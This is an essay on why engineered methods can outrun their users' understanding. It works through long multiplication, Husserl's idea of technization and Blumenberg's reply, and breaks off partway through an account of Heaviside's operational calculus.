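# Why engineered systems can outrun their designers' understanding

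## Using a method and understanding it

Engineers and mathematicians often get right results from methods they cannot fully explain. In many cases an explanation exists, but the user has never learned it. In others nobody has one, not even the inventor, and people keep using the method because it works. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1930s, when Edmund Husserl used the term "technization" for the process by which reasoning with understood concepts becomes the skilled application of rules. Computer simulation, and later machine learning, revived the argument.

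Long multiplication is a small, familiar example. To work out 47 × 36, a child starts with the 6. Six sevens are 42, so the child writes 2 and carries 4. Six fours are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so the first line reads 282. The child then writes a 0 at the right-hand end of the second line and does the same with the 3. Three sevens are 21, so the child writes 1 and carries 2. Three fours are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, so the second line reads 1,410. The two lines add up to 1,692.

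Two facts explain why this works. One is place value: the 4 in 47 stands for four tens, and the 3 in 36 for three tens. The other is the distributive law, by which multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding, so that a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c. Together they give

47 × 36 = 47 × (30 + 6) = 47 × 30 + 47 × 6 = 1,410 + 282 = 1,692.

The law applies again within each line. In the first line, 47 × 6 is 40 × 6 plus 7 × 6, or 240 + 42, and "carrying the 4" adds the four tens in 42 to the 24 tens in 240. The second line ends in 0 because the 3 stands for thirty, and 47 × 30 is ten times 47 × 3.

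A child can know none of this and still get 1,692, because the procedure doesn't use the explanation. Hurst and Huntley (2020), in *Distributivity, partitioning, and the multiplication algorithm*, tested 36 pupils aged nine to eleven at one school in the south-west of England. Twenty-eight of them got 29 × 37 right, 25 by the standard written method. Only 11 of the 28 could explain the distributive property in terms of splitting numbers into parts, and only ten could explain why making a factor ten times larger makes the product ten times larger, which is the reason for the zero in the second line. One boy got the right answer by the standard method but met none of the seven criteria for knowing the mathematics behind it. The sample is tiny. It also shows some connection between understanding and correct answers, since none of the eight pupils who got the multiplication wrong could identify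 or explain the distributive property. Perhaps knowing why the method works helps a child to get it right, or perhaps the same children are good at both.

Skemp (1976), writing for mathematics teachers, called what such a pupil has learned "rules without reasons". He had kept the word "understanding" for "knowing both what to do and why" until a colleague, Stieg Mellin-Olsen, pointed out that people also used it for knowing the rules alone. Learning rules by drill has some merit, though. According to an essay published by the American Federation of Teachers, an automatic skill leaves the mind free for the harder parts of a problem, and pupils who skip the skill and go straight to the concept often end up with a superficial grasp of the concept as well.

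### Five things to know about a method

Long multiplication is a technique, a procedure that a person can carry out by following its rules without knowing why they work. It is also a formal method, meaning a technique that applies fixed rules to signs, regardless of what the signs stand for. A child multiplying 47 by another number follows the same steps whether the 47 stands for sheep or shillings.

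A method is reliable if it gives correct or acceptable results in a large share of the cases in which people use it. Some philosophers who defend the use of computer simulations mean much the same by the word. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), they hold that scientists are entitled to believe the output of a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can inspect its workings. Other philosophers dispute this view.

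A method's reliability depends on the cases that come up as well as on the method itself. Long multiplication is always right if done without slips, but most methods are more like the schoolroom shortcut for multiplying a two-digit number by 11, which works only for some numbers. The shortcut is to write the sum of the two digits between them, so 23 × 11 becomes 253. This also works for 52 and 71, but for 47 it gives 4, 11, 7 instead of 517. It works for exactly forty-five of the ninety two-digit numbers, those whose digits add up to nine or less. A child whose worksheet contains only such numbers will find the shortcut reliable, although it would be wrong half the time on two-digit numbers picked at random.

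A user of this shortcut, or of any other method, may know five different things about it:

- Its steps. Here, add the digits and put the sum in the middle.
- A proof that its results are correct. A number with digits a and b is 10a + b, and (10a + b) × 11 = 100a + 10(a + b) + b. The sum a + b therefore belongs in the tens place, so long as it is a single digit.
- Why it does well on the inputs that people meet in practice. On the worksheet it does well because the teacher chose small digits. This is a fact about the inputs, and nobody could read it off the proof.
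- Where it fails. Here, wherever the digits add up to ten or more.
- What a change to it would do. Someone who sees why 47 goes wrong can mend the shortcut by carrying the extra ten into the hundreds.

Knowing which parts of a method can safely be changed is easy to undervalue, because a user who never alters the method never needs it. *Partial-Products Multiplication Algorithm*, a teaching document from the American school curriculum Everyday Mathematics, has pupils work out 58 × 37 by splitting both numbers into tens and units, multiplying the parts and adding the products. They may start from the left or the right, because the order doesn't affect the answer. But if a pupil working out 47 × 36 by long multiplication leaves the zero off the second line, the lines are 282 and 141, and the total is 423 instead of 1,692. To a pupil who knows only the steps, both changes look like small departures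 from what the teacher did.

Conceptual understanding of a method means knowing what its terms mean, why it works, where it stops working and what a change to it would do. Someone can follow the method's steps, or a proof that it works, without having this understanding. For example, a reader can check and accept every line of a proof and still have no idea what would happen if one of its assumptions were slightly false.

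Engineers have lacked different kinds of understanding of their methods at different times. In the 1890s, the English electrical engineer Oliver Heaviside used steps that gave right answers, but he had no proof that mathematicians would accept. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Its answers had a good mathematical basis from the start, but for decades its users could not explain why it ran so quickly on real problems. Control engineers in the 1960s and 1970s could prove that a controller was the best possible for their model of a machine, but the proof did not guarantee that the controller would still work well if the model was slightly wrong. Engineers can write out every arithmetical step in a trained neural network and still be unable to explain why those steps produce a good answer.

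### Understanding as foresight

An explanation is useful to someone who builds things mostly for what it allows them to do. De Jong and De Haro base their account on this idea in *Technological Understanding*, a paper that the philosophy journal *Synthese* accepted in February 2026. They start from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt's view that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. De Regt counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations". For example, a meteorologist finds the theory of storms intelligible if they can tell roughly what warmer seas will do to a storm before running any numbers.

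De Jong and De Haro adapt de Regt's account by replacing the phenomenon with a practical aim and the theory with an artefact. People understand an aim technologically if they can realise it by using an artefact. The artefact must first be intelligible to them, which means they can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating it without actually operating it. A radiologist, for example, can predict how different settings of the magnetic fields and radio pulses will change an MRI image without running every scan. The same scanner is a black box to most patients. The requirement is stricter for designers, who have to reason about how a change in the physical structure would change what the artefact does, and so whether it would still serve its aim.

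The criterion also applies fairly well to arithmetic. A pupil who can say, before working out 47 × 36, that the answer must be a little less than 50 × 36, which is 1,800, can foresee roughly what the method will produce and will not hand in an answer of 423.

There is a difficulty in the account, however. Taken by itself, the criterion for understanding an aim is a criterion of success: if the artefact achieves the aim, the aim is understood. De Jong and De Haro accordingly hold that successful design always demonstrates understanding, and they can hold this because they think that nobody could design a working artefact that was unintelligible to its designer. For an MRI scanner that is very plausible. It is much less so where a designer arrives at a working artefact by trial and error, or by letting a computer search through millions of candidates, and cannot foresee what the result will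 do when conditions change. Success and foresight then come apart, and foresight looks like the better mark of understanding, since success is also available to the boy with his rules. (De Jong and De Haro concentrate on material artefacts, and say only that they believe the framework could be adapted to software.)

### Opacity, and whose ignorance it is

Philosophers usually call this lack of knowledge epistemic opacity, a term that comes from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The relevant elements are, roughly, those that bear on whether one is justified in believing the result. Humphreys does not specify them further, and says that they depend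 on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention.

Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, and it is very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples how books are bound and what happens inside one's own computer. Ramón Alvarado, a philosopher whose work the entry discusses, objects that calling a technology opaque in this way conveys nothing distinctive about it. That seems right. Long multiplication was opaque to the boy in the English school but presumably not to his teacher, and the boy may have learned the reasons for it a year later without any change in the method.

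Humphreys has a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of the relevant elements. He argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Consulting a colleague does not help, since the colleague has the same kind of brain. Humphreys dates this new situation to the 1940s, when scientists first used electronic machines to do part of the work of applying a theory.

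Humphreys himself points to a way around even essential opacity. Scientists often simulate because they cannot solve their equations exactly. If mathematicians found exact solutions, he says, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. The old computation would be just as long, but nobody would need it to get from the equations to the result. So essential opacity belongs to a particular method of getting an answer, and a later generation may find another method.

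Opacity is different from a lack of conceptual understanding. The boy who multiplied by rote knew every step but not why the steps worked. A physicist who runs a simulation may know what the equations mean, why the numerical method approximates them and roughly where the approximation breaks down, but could not follow the individual steps in a lifetime. One could stretch "relevant elements" to include reasons as well as steps, which would make the boy's multiplication opaque to him too, but Humphreys is mostly concerned with steps that go by too fast for anyone to examine.

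How much it matters that someone doesn't understand a system depends on who that person is. Schliesser (2026), in the blog post *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes opacity as the inability of the responsible person to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a desirable output. A reader objected that he did not know how his refrigerator or phone worked, or what pasteurisation does to milk. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent and so depends on the circumstances. Another reader proposed testing whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes when something fails. They generally can for a spoilt batch of milk or a broken bicycle, and often can for a crashed aircraft, though they may have to lay out the recovered pieces in a hangar. The customer's ignorance is harmless in these cases because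 experts can work out what went wrong. The test also fits Alvarado's remark that opacity matters most to someone trying to find out how something fails.

A system has outrun its designers' understanding when even the experts cannot supply the missing knowledge, whether that is a proof, an explanation of why the method works well in practice, or an account of where it will fail.

Something similar can happen even when somebody knows each piece. In another post, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser describes the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution, when France was adopting the decimal system. Prony divided the calculation among many human computers, who each needed to know only their own step. A master mathematician could survey the whole and, in principle, check any line of it, and Charles Babbage later modelled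 his calculating engine on this arrangement. Schliesser contrasts it with a passage from Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776) about the goods that an ordinary day-labourer owns. No one surveys the whole process of producing those goods, and Smith wrote that the number of people who had some part in it "exceeds all computation".

Humphreys notes the parallel between divided work and computation but insists that the opacity has very different sources in the two. When people divide the work, someone understands, or once understood, each part, and we can at least imagine those people reconstructing the whole together. Whether they could do so in practice depends on how many of them there are, what they wrote down, and how many have left or died.

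## Husserl on mathematics turning into technique, and Blumenberg's reply

More than a century before Prony divided up his tables, the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described how one person can reason correctly about something without having it in mind. His example, in the paper *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas* (1684), was a polygon with a thousand equal sides, which nobody can picture clearly. Someone reasoning about it uses the words in place of the ideas, without stopping to consider what a side is, what equality is, or that a thousand is the cube of ten. Leibniz called this thinking "blind or symbolic" and said that people rely on it in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else.

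Leibniz on the whole counted the practice as a gain, even though he called it "blind." People can't think of all the parts of a complicated idea at once, so without signs they could hardly reason about it. He designed notations all his life. A month before the *Meditations* came out, he published the rules of the differential calculus in the same journal, using the dx that students still write. He hoped that people would one day settle their disputes by putting them into symbols and calculating.

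Leibniz did see a danger that people who use words without examining the ideas behind them will use some that have no coherent idea behind them. For example, "the fastest possible motion" is contradictory, because if the rim of a wheel moved at that speed, the tip of a spoke extended beyond the rim would move faster. His remedy was to break a doubtful idea into its parts and look for a contradiction, and someone who had done this once could go back to reasoning blindly.

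Edmund Husserl, who trained as a mathematician before turning to philosophy, began from the same fact about signs. Over the next forty-five years he came to worry about it much more than Leibniz had.

### Numbers too large to grasp

A person can look at four cups on a table and grasp directly that there are four. In his first book, *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891), Husserl held that this kind of grasp extends from two to about twelve, according to Woelert's *Husserl on symbolic technologies and meaning-constitution*. People can think of a number like 11,938 only through a sign that stands in for it, so nearly all of arithmetic has to work on signs.

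Husserl also thought that the signs had to be written. A reader can take in a numeral at a glance, helped by the regular order of the digits, while a listener is likely to forget a very long number word before it ends. A numeral also stays on the page and is much easier to work on by rule, so that a person calculating "derives sign from sign", in Husserl's words. He called this the "method of sensible signs" and regarded it as the logical method of arithmetic, not an inferior substitute.

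Once people are good at the method, however, they can do without the concepts, and they do so even with small numbers, where they could have had the concepts in mind. A child who says "six sevens are 42" is not thinking of six groups of seven things. Husserl found this acceptable for practical purposes, but he held that someone who calculates this way has a technique, and that arithmetical knowledge is something more.

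Woelert finds three views of written signs in the book, and they don't fit together well. In some passages, the signs run parallel to the concepts and merely extend their reach. In others, they replace the concepts. In a few, Husserl suggests that signs help create the concepts of large numbers, but he never developed that idea.

### The ingenious technician

Nine years later, in section 71 of the *Prolegomena to Pure Logic* (1900), Husserl called the mathematician an "ingenious technician". He thought mathematicians construct theories without a final insight into what a theory is or what its basic concepts mean, much as a mechanic can build a machine without a final insight into the laws of nature. He meant this as a division of labour, not an insult. Mathematicians should build the theories and solve the problems, and philosophers should ask what the concepts mean. He even defended the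 mathematicians who were taking over formal logic against the philosophers who resented it.

Elsewhere in the *Prolegomena*, Husserl discussed the physicist Ernst Mach and the philosopher Richard Avenarius's idea that science is a way of saving mental effort. Woelert reports Husserl's observation that people are most inclined to apply a method mechanically when somebody has proved "once and for all" that it works. A good proof lets people stop thinking about the matter, though one might expect it to protect them from thoughtlessness. Most people who use the quadratic formula learned it with a proof, or at least know that one exists, and have never needed the proof since.

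By 1929 Husserl was more worried. In the introduction to *Formal and Transcendental Logic*, he wrote that science had become a kind of theoretical technique which, like a craft, depended more on practical skill than on insight into why its procedures succeed. The division of labour of 1900 had failed because the technicians had continued their work but nobody had supplied that insight.

Husserl's last book was *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology*, whose first two parts appeared in 1936. In it, he used the word "technization" for mathematics turning into technique and tried to explain how this had come about.

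### From surveying to algebra

*The Concealment of Meaning* (Zhou, 2026) follows Husserl's account of how geometry grew out of practical work such as measuring land and planing boards. Better tools make straighter edges, and one can always imagine a straighter one. The perfectly straight line is the limit of this series, and no carpenter will ever produce it. Geometers took such limits as their objects. Measurement also gave different people common standards, which helped make a triangle the same thing for everybody.

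In Husserl's telling, Galileo then extended geometry to the whole of nature. Shapes were easy to treat mathematically, but warmth and colour have no ideal figures for a measurement to approach. Such qualities had to be measured indirectly, through a shape or length that changes with them. With a thermometer, for example, the physicist reads the length of a column of liquid and calls it the temperature. Husserl accepted this procedure, but he objected that later thinkers took the mathematical description for nature itself, and so took "for true being what in truth is only a method". Woelert's *Technology, knowledge, governance* puts this remark at the centre of Husserl's criticism.

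Husserl's main example of technization is the algebraic treatment of geometry, which René Descartes published in 1637. For Greek geometers, the product of two lengths was an area and the product of three was a volume, and they had no figure for the product of four. Descartes chose a unit length and used similar triangles to define the product of two lengths as another length. x², x³ and x⁴ were then all lengths, so people could add them without asking what an area plus a volume might be. Very few people who say "x squared" today are thinking of a square.

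Husserl called this process sedimentation. An idea that someone once actively thought through becomes fixed in a sign, later ideas build on it, and people use the sign without going back to the original thinking. Writing makes this possible because written signs outlast the people who first understood them. Woelert explains that readers can in principle "reactivate" the original meaning by thinking it through again, but Husserl regarded this as the exception. He thought most readers take over the meaning passively, which he saw as a constant danger to any thinking that aims at clarity.

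A school problem shows how much a person can leave out. Suppose that points A and B are three metres apart, and we want every point that is twice as far from A as from B. Place A at 0 on a horizontal axis and B at 3. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance from a point (x, y) to A is x² + y², and the squared distance to B is (x − 3)² + y². Twice the distance means four times the squared distance, so

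x² + y² = 4[(x − 3)² + y²].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

3x² − 24x + 36 + 3y² = 0,

and dividing by 3 and rearranging gives

(x − 4)² + y² = 4.

This is the equation of a circle with a radius of two metres, centred one metre beyond B. The student can get from the first equation to the last without thinking about points or distances, and the term −24x, which appears along the way, corresponds to nothing in the drawing.

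Someone who solves the problem the old way has to keep looking at the figure. They draw lines from a point P on the curve to A and B, then bisect the angle at P. Euclid proved that this bisector cuts the line AB in the same ratio as the distances PA and PB, so it meets the line at 2. For a similar reason, the bisector of the outer angle at P meets the extended line at 6. The two bisectors are always at right angles, so the segment from 2 to 6 always spans a right angle at P, and the points where it does so form a circle with that segment as its diameter. This argument takes more ingenuity than the algebra and would not help much with the next problem on the page. But a reader who follows it can see why the answer is a circle, while the student who did the algebra discovers this only in the last line, by recognising the form of an equation.

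Husserl compared work of this kind to "a game of cards or chess", because the player needs only the rules for arranging the signs. Woelert distinguishes the use of formal methods from technization, the change that tends to follow in the thinking of the people who use them. The two are hard to separate in practice, since the algebra is quick and dependable because it can be done without thinking about circles. Zhou distinguishes three steps in the wider process. Mathematics becomes an operation on symbols, then its application to nature becomes a technique, and finally the natural sciences that rely on it become techniques too.

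### What mastery would require

The best-known passage in Husserl's *Crisis* likens science to a reliable and obviously useful machine that "everyone can learn to operate correctly" without understanding how such an achievement is possible (quoted in Ierna 2026, *Husserl's Crisis from the Philosophy of Science to the Politics of Science*). What would the operators have to know for Husserl to agree that they had mastered their domain?

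They would have to know what their terms refer to, be able to trace a formula back to the counting or measuring that first gave it a meaning, and be able to explain why this kind of method suits this kind of object. In the school problem, this means knowing why a pair of numbers can serve as a point, and what using Pythagoras's theorem assumes about space. The theorem holds on a flat surface, so if A and B were cities three thousand kilometres apart on the globe, the first equation would be wrong. Every later step would still be correct algebra, so a student who knows only the steps would have no way to notice the error.

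So far this is close to what conceptual understanding of any method involves. But Husserl thought the practitioners of a science should also know what the part of reality they study ultimately is, how it relates to everything else that exists, and how the human mind comes to know it. He believed that only a universal philosophy could provide this knowledge, and that his own, phenomenology, had made a start on it.

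Success doesn't supply this knowledge. *What is the Crisis of Western Sciences?* (Trizio, 2016) describes Husserl's reason, which he gave in lectures in 1906 and 1907. Materialists, idealists and positivists of the time disagreed completely about what matter is, yet they all accepted the same mechanics and acoustics. If the results fit every one of these views, no quantity of results will show which is right. The same reasoning applies to ordinary methods. A student can get full marks on a hundred problems about flat surfaces with or without knowing why Pythagoras's theorem holds, so we can't infer from the marks whether the student knows why, or what they would do with a globe.

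In *Philosophy and the Crisis of European Man*, a lecture in Vienna, Husserl (1935) praised mathematical physics as "a technical marvel" and a triumph of the human spirit. A few lines later he added, in brackets, that from a certain point of view the exact sciences were no more rational than the Egyptian pyramids. He did not explain the comparison. Earlier in the lecture he had listed architecture among the crafts that had dependable methods before science existed, so he probably had the builders in mind. They knew how to make a pyramid stand, but they had inherited their procedures and could not have derived them from principles. Husserl thought physicists were in a similar position because they took for granted both the everyday world in which they read their instruments and their own activity in reading them.

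Husserl chose a poor example of this. He said that Einstein had changed the formulas for space and time without asking how formulas get their meaning from the world in which people live. But Einstein began his 1905 paper on special relativity by asking what it means to say that two distant events happen at the same time, and he answered by describing what someone with clocks and light signals would do. A physicist had himself traced a basic term back to the measurements behind it. The episode supports Husserl's view that such work is valuable, but it counts against his view that the sciences cannot do it for themselves.

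### What sort of crisis

Trizio argues that many commentators misread Husserl when they take him to mean that science is in crisis because it no longer offers people any guidance on how to live. On the first page of the *Crisis*, Husserl defines the crisis of a science as a state in which its "genuine scientific character" has become questionable. In the next section he describes the loss of meaning for life and says explicitly that it does not concern the scientific character of the sciences, so by his own definition it cannot be the crisis he is looking for. He also puts the word "crisis" in quotation marks when he uses it for that loss. On Trizio's reading, the two troubles are separate, though both followed from the collapse of the old hope that philosophy would unite all knowledge in one system.

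Husserl accepted that the sciences were useful and, Trizio insists, that they found truths. He would not have called a procedure a science if all it did was predict well. But he thought scientists lacked a clear account of what their truths are about. He once wrote that true statements have no intrinsic value "without something further".

*The Crisis of Western Sciences and Husserl's Critique in the Vienna Lecture* rejects both readings and looks for the crisis in Husserl's ideas about history and the lifeworld, his name for the world as people meet it in daily life, before any science. But Trizio seems to be right about the text of the opening sections. On his reading, a failing of this kind could last for centuries without any working scientist noticing it, which raises the question of why scientists should care. Trizio leaves open how far such unclarity slows a science down. He says only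 that a theoretical technique may achieve a great deal and then get stuck on a question that nobody can answer without going back to the foundations. This seems to have happened in physics around 1905.

Ierna offers a more recent example. When researchers in psychology and medicine found that many published experiments gave different results when repeated, they proposed larger samples and a stricter threshold for statistical significance, 0.005 instead of 0.05. Ierna objects that these remedies only refine the measurement, when researchers should have asked whether human thought and action can be measured in this way. The objection is a little unfair, because the remedies do reduce the number of results that are due to chance. But a stricter threshold can't help a psychologist whose questionnaire measures the wrong thing, and a psychologist who has learned statistics as a set of rules may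 not see that these are different problems.

### Blumenberg's reply

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg answered Husserl in his 1963 essay "Lifeworld and Technization". He accepted Husserl's account of how mathematics had turned into technique, and most of Husserl's ideal of science, but argued that the ideal itself makes technization necessary.

In the Vienna lecture Husserl had defined science as "an infinity of tasks", of which people have completed a finite number at any given time. The completed tasks serve as premises for the next. Blumenberg pointed out that nobody lives long enough to repeat every insight on which a mature science rests and then add to it. Science therefore needs methods that one generation can hand to the next without also handing over the original insights, and for Blumenberg this is the purpose of a method. Husserl had spoken of a loss of meaning, as if people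 had been careless with it. Blumenberg replied that they had given the meaning up because they could not otherwise have continued the task Husserl had set them.

If each generation discovered as much as a newcomer could fully rethink in one year, and a career lasted forty years, then after forty generations a newcomer who insisted on rethinking everything would need a whole career to catch up with current knowledge. This example overstates the difficulty for Husserl in one respect, because earlier work becomes easier to understand. A good textbook proof is often far shorter than the original, and a student can now learn in a term what took Leibniz's contemporaries decades. This postpones the difficulty, perhaps for a long time in a narrow field, but doesn't remove it. It helps least in a subject like engineering, where one project may draw on a dozen fields.

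Blumenberg also argued against Husserl's cure, which was to send scientists back to the lifeworld, a layer of experience beneath all technique. He compared an old-fashioned doorbell, which the visitor sounds by hand by pulling or turning something, with an electric one. The visitor who presses a button only sets off a ready-made effect behind the wall, and the same button might as well have switched on a light. After a while people take the button for granted, and the lifeworld consists of what people take for granted. If that is so, scientists cannot return to a layer beneath all technique, because techniques keep becoming part of it. Woelert reports a related objection of Blumenberg's, that the pure lifeworld is itself the product of a method, since one arrives at it only by abstracting from how people actually live.

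This second argument seems to me to work less well than the first against the modest version of Husserl's proposal. A person can ask where the term "temperature" came from and get a useful answer about thermometers without assuming that anyone ever lived in a world without tools.

### Whitehead and Woelert

The English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had made an optimistic case for technique about 25 years before the *Crisis*. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), he attacked the standard advice that we should always think about what we are doing. Civilization advances, he wrote, as people become able to perform more important operations "without thinking about them". He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses, and should be saved for decisive moments. A good notation spares the brain unnecessary work. Before Europeans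 had Arabic numerals, Whitehead pointed out, dividing whole numbers took real mathematical talent.

There is much truth in this, and it agrees with what teachers have found about drill. Woelert makes the same point about research, arguing that a science whose members constantly questioned their own methods and concepts "would practically not go anywhere". But Whitehead's comparison with cavalry saved for the decisive moment holds only if the ability to think about an operation lasts without use, and he wrote as though it would. If people stop thinking about an operation for long enough, there may be nobody left who can think about it when something goes wrong.

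Woelert's main criticism of Husserl returns to the idea that Husserl touched on in 1891 and then dropped, that signs make new ideas possible as well as storing and speeding up existing ones. His chief example is the coordinate grid together with the algebraic equation. He thinks nobody could have arrived at the modern concept of space as a single mathematical object by pure thought and written it down afterwards.

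The school problem can be made to show this with one small change. Replace "twice as far" by "k times as far", and the equation becomes

(1 − k²)(x² + y²) + 6k²x − 9k² = 0.

For k = 2 it describes the same circle as before. As k falls towards 1, the circle grows without limit. At k = 1 the first term vanishes and leaves x = 1.5, the straight line halfway between A and B. The equation puts the line and the circle in one family, though they look quite different when drawn. We can also add coordinates, say z and w, and reason confidently about a sphere in four dimensions. Nobody has ever seen such a sphere, so it would be strange to say that the signs have buried an original intuition of it.

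Husserl could reply that we understand the four-dimensional case only because we understood the flat one first. That is true, but it makes the original experience a starting point that no longer contains all the meaning. His later work also counts against him. He came to hold that geometry is fully objective, the same for everyone at all times, only because people have written it down. Woelert points out that, if so, writing can hardly be a mere container for ideas that were already complete without it.

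### How much of the argument is left

None of these replies undermines Husserl's central observation that the features that make a formal method useful also let people use it successfully without understanding it. Blumenberg and Whitehead say that the method's usefulness is worth the loss of understanding, which concedes that understanding is lost. Woelert criticises nearly everything Husserl says about signs but accepts this observation, and thinks that the risk grows as the tools get better. The argument that a method's success cannot show whether anybody understands it also still holds.

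Husserl's standard for mastery is harder to defend. Blumenberg is right that no individual could meet it across a whole science, and few scientists will agree that their knowledge is incomplete until a universal philosophy has grounded it. A weaker standard is defensible: somebody in the community should be able to recover the reasons for a method when they are needed. One of Schliesser's readers proposed much the same test for refrigerators and aircraft. This standard allows most people to work blindly most of the time, as Leibniz did. It also makes Husserl's worry about sedimentation relevant, because reasons that nobody has used for two generations may be hard to recover, even if they are all in the library.

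Husserl and Blumenberg both assume that the insight came first. Husserl's sediment was once a living thought, and Blumenberg's inherited methods leave behind an insight that somebody originally had. This fits geometry fairly well, but not the calculus that Leibniz published in 1684, which mathematicians used with enormous success for well over a century before anyone could say satisfactorily what dx meant. Karl Weierstrass, whom the young Husserl had assisted in Berlin, was one of the mathematicians who finally gave the calculus a rigorous foundation. Before then, there was no buried meaning to reactivate, and users of the calculus had to go by whether the answers came out right, as Heaviside did with his operators two centuries after Leibniz.

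## Heaviside's operational calculus: right answers before a proof

Early users of calculus found the slope of the curve y = x² by letting x grow by a tiny amount o. Then y grows by (x + o)² − x², which is 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives 2x + o, and dropping the leftover o gives the slope, 2x. The philosopher George Berkeley objected in *The Analyst* (1734) that o can't be nonzero when one divides by it and zero a line later. He did not dispute the answers, but thought that two errors cancelled, so that mathematicians arrived "though not at Science, yet at Truth". In the nineteenth century Augustin-Louis Cauchy, Weierstrass and others replaced the trick with limits. They defined the slope as the number that 2x + o approaches as o shrinks, so o never has to be zero. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed that the old reasoning could be kept almost unchanged. He constructed a number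 system with infinitely small numbers, in which dropping o means rounding to the nearest ordinary number.

Oliver Heaviside (1850–1925), a former telegraph operator who had taught himself mathematics, put electrical engineers in much the same position. His early work was on telegraph cables. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had treated a signal on a long cable as diffusing like heat along a bar. According to Physics Today's *Oliver Heaviside*, Heaviside extended this theory between 1874 and 1881 to include leakage and self-induction, and showed that signals could also travel back and forth as waves. Engineers wanted to know what the current does just after an operator presses the key, because these brief effects limit how fast a line can carry messages.

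### Treating "differentiate" as a number

Heaviside wrote p for "differentiate with respect to time", so that pi is the rate at which a current i is changing. The voltage across a resistance R is Ri. The voltage across a coil of inductance L is L times the rate of change of the current, or Lpi. If a constant voltage E is switched on across the two in series, then

E = Ri + Lpi = (R + Lp)i.

This looks like Ohm's law with R + Lp in place of the resistance, and Heaviside called such expressions resistance operators. If p were a number, anyone could solve the equation:

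i = E/(R + Lp).

Mathematicians in Britain and France had manipulated symbols for differentiation in this way since before Heaviside was born. The difficulty is to say what dividing by R + Lp means. In the second volume of Heaviside's *Electromagnetic Theory* (1899), he expanded the fraction by ordinary division, in powers of 1/p:

i = (E/R)[(R/L)(1/p) − (R/L)²(1/p²) + (R/L)³(1/p³) − …].

Since p means "differentiate", he took 1/p to mean "integrate, starting from t = 0", the moment when the switch closes. Integrating the constant 1 once gives t, integrating again gives t²/2, and integrating n times gives tⁿ/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. So

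i = (E/R)[Rt/L − (Rt/L)²/2! + (Rt/L)³/3! − …].

The exponential function e^(−x) has the series 1 − x + x²/2! − x³/3! + …, so the square bracket is 1 minus an exponential, and

i = (E/R)(1 − e^(−Rt/L)).

With 10 volts, 5 ohms and half a henry, the current climbs towards 2 amperes and reaches 1.26 after a tenth of a second.

Anyone can check this answer without using operators. Ri is E − Ee^(−Rt/L), and L times the rate of change of i is Ee^(−Rt/L). They add up to E, as they should, and the current is zero at t = 0. This shows that the answer is right, but not why treating p as a number produced it or whether the next answer will be right too.

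The algebra could also have led somewhere else. If p is a number, 1/(R + Lp) has a second expansion, in rising powers of p, which gives

i = (E/R)[1 − (L/R)p + (L/R)²p² − …].

After the switch closes, E is constant, so its derivatives are zero and only E/R is left. That is the current the circuit eventually settles to, but it is badly wrong at the start. The user cannot tell from the algebra which expansion to choose.

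Heaviside also had a shortcut, the expansion theorem. For a resistance operator Z, it gives

i = E/Z₀ + E Σ e^(pt)/(p × dZ/dp),

where Z₀ is Z with p set to zero, and the sum runs over the values of p that make Z zero. For the coil, Z₀ is R, the only such value is −R/L, and dZ/dp is L. The formula then gives the same current as before. Heaviside knew that the theorem did not always apply, but he declined to state its conditions. He thought a complete statement would be useless in practice, and that readers should learn from examples where the theorem worked.

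### A current that is already flowing

A person can multiply by a number and then divide by it, or do the two in the opposite order, and get the same result. This isn't true of differentiating and integrating. Take f(t) = t + 3. Integrating it from 0 gives t²/2 + 3t, and differentiating that returns t + 3. But if we differentiate first we get 1, and integrating from 0 then gives t. The 3 has gone. In general,

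p(1/p)f = f, but (1/p)pf = f − f(0).

If the coil in the example already carries 1 ampere when the switch closes, Heaviside's algebra still gives the same answer as before, with a current that starts from zero. The correct answer has an extra term, the initial current times e^(−Rt/L), so the current after a tenth of a second is 1.63 amperes instead of 1.26.

The fault did not show up in the problems Heaviside usually solved. *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* (Dead Reckonings, 2007) explains that he generally asked what happens when a constant voltage is applied to a previously dead circuit. In that case f(0) is zero, and the order makes no difference. The American telephone engineer John Carson (1926) later stated the condition explicitly: every applied force and current must be zero before t = 0.

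When there was a current at the start, Heaviside used a physical argument. He imagined a sudden kick of voltage that would have set the current going, and treated it as another input. With a kick of the right size, the same algebra produces exactly the missing term. He also warned that engineers' quick rule for alternating voltages could fail in a related way. The rule assumes that the current swings evenly about zero, but if someone switches on an alternating voltage across a coil with no resistance at the instant when the voltage is zero, the current keeps swinging between zero and a maximum. Heaviside therefore knew a good deal about where his rules failed, but only case by case.

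### Half a differentiation

Telegraph cables took him into stranger territory. On a cable with resistance R and capacitance S per unit of length, and with negligible leakage and self-induction, the voltage V at distance x from the sending end obeys

∂²V/∂x² = RSpV.

If p is a number and the cable is infinitely long, the solution is V = V₀e^(−x√(RSp)), where V₀ is the applied voltage. The current entering the cable is then V₀√(S/R) times √p. But if p means "differentiate once", √p should mean "differentiate half a time", which has no obvious meaning.

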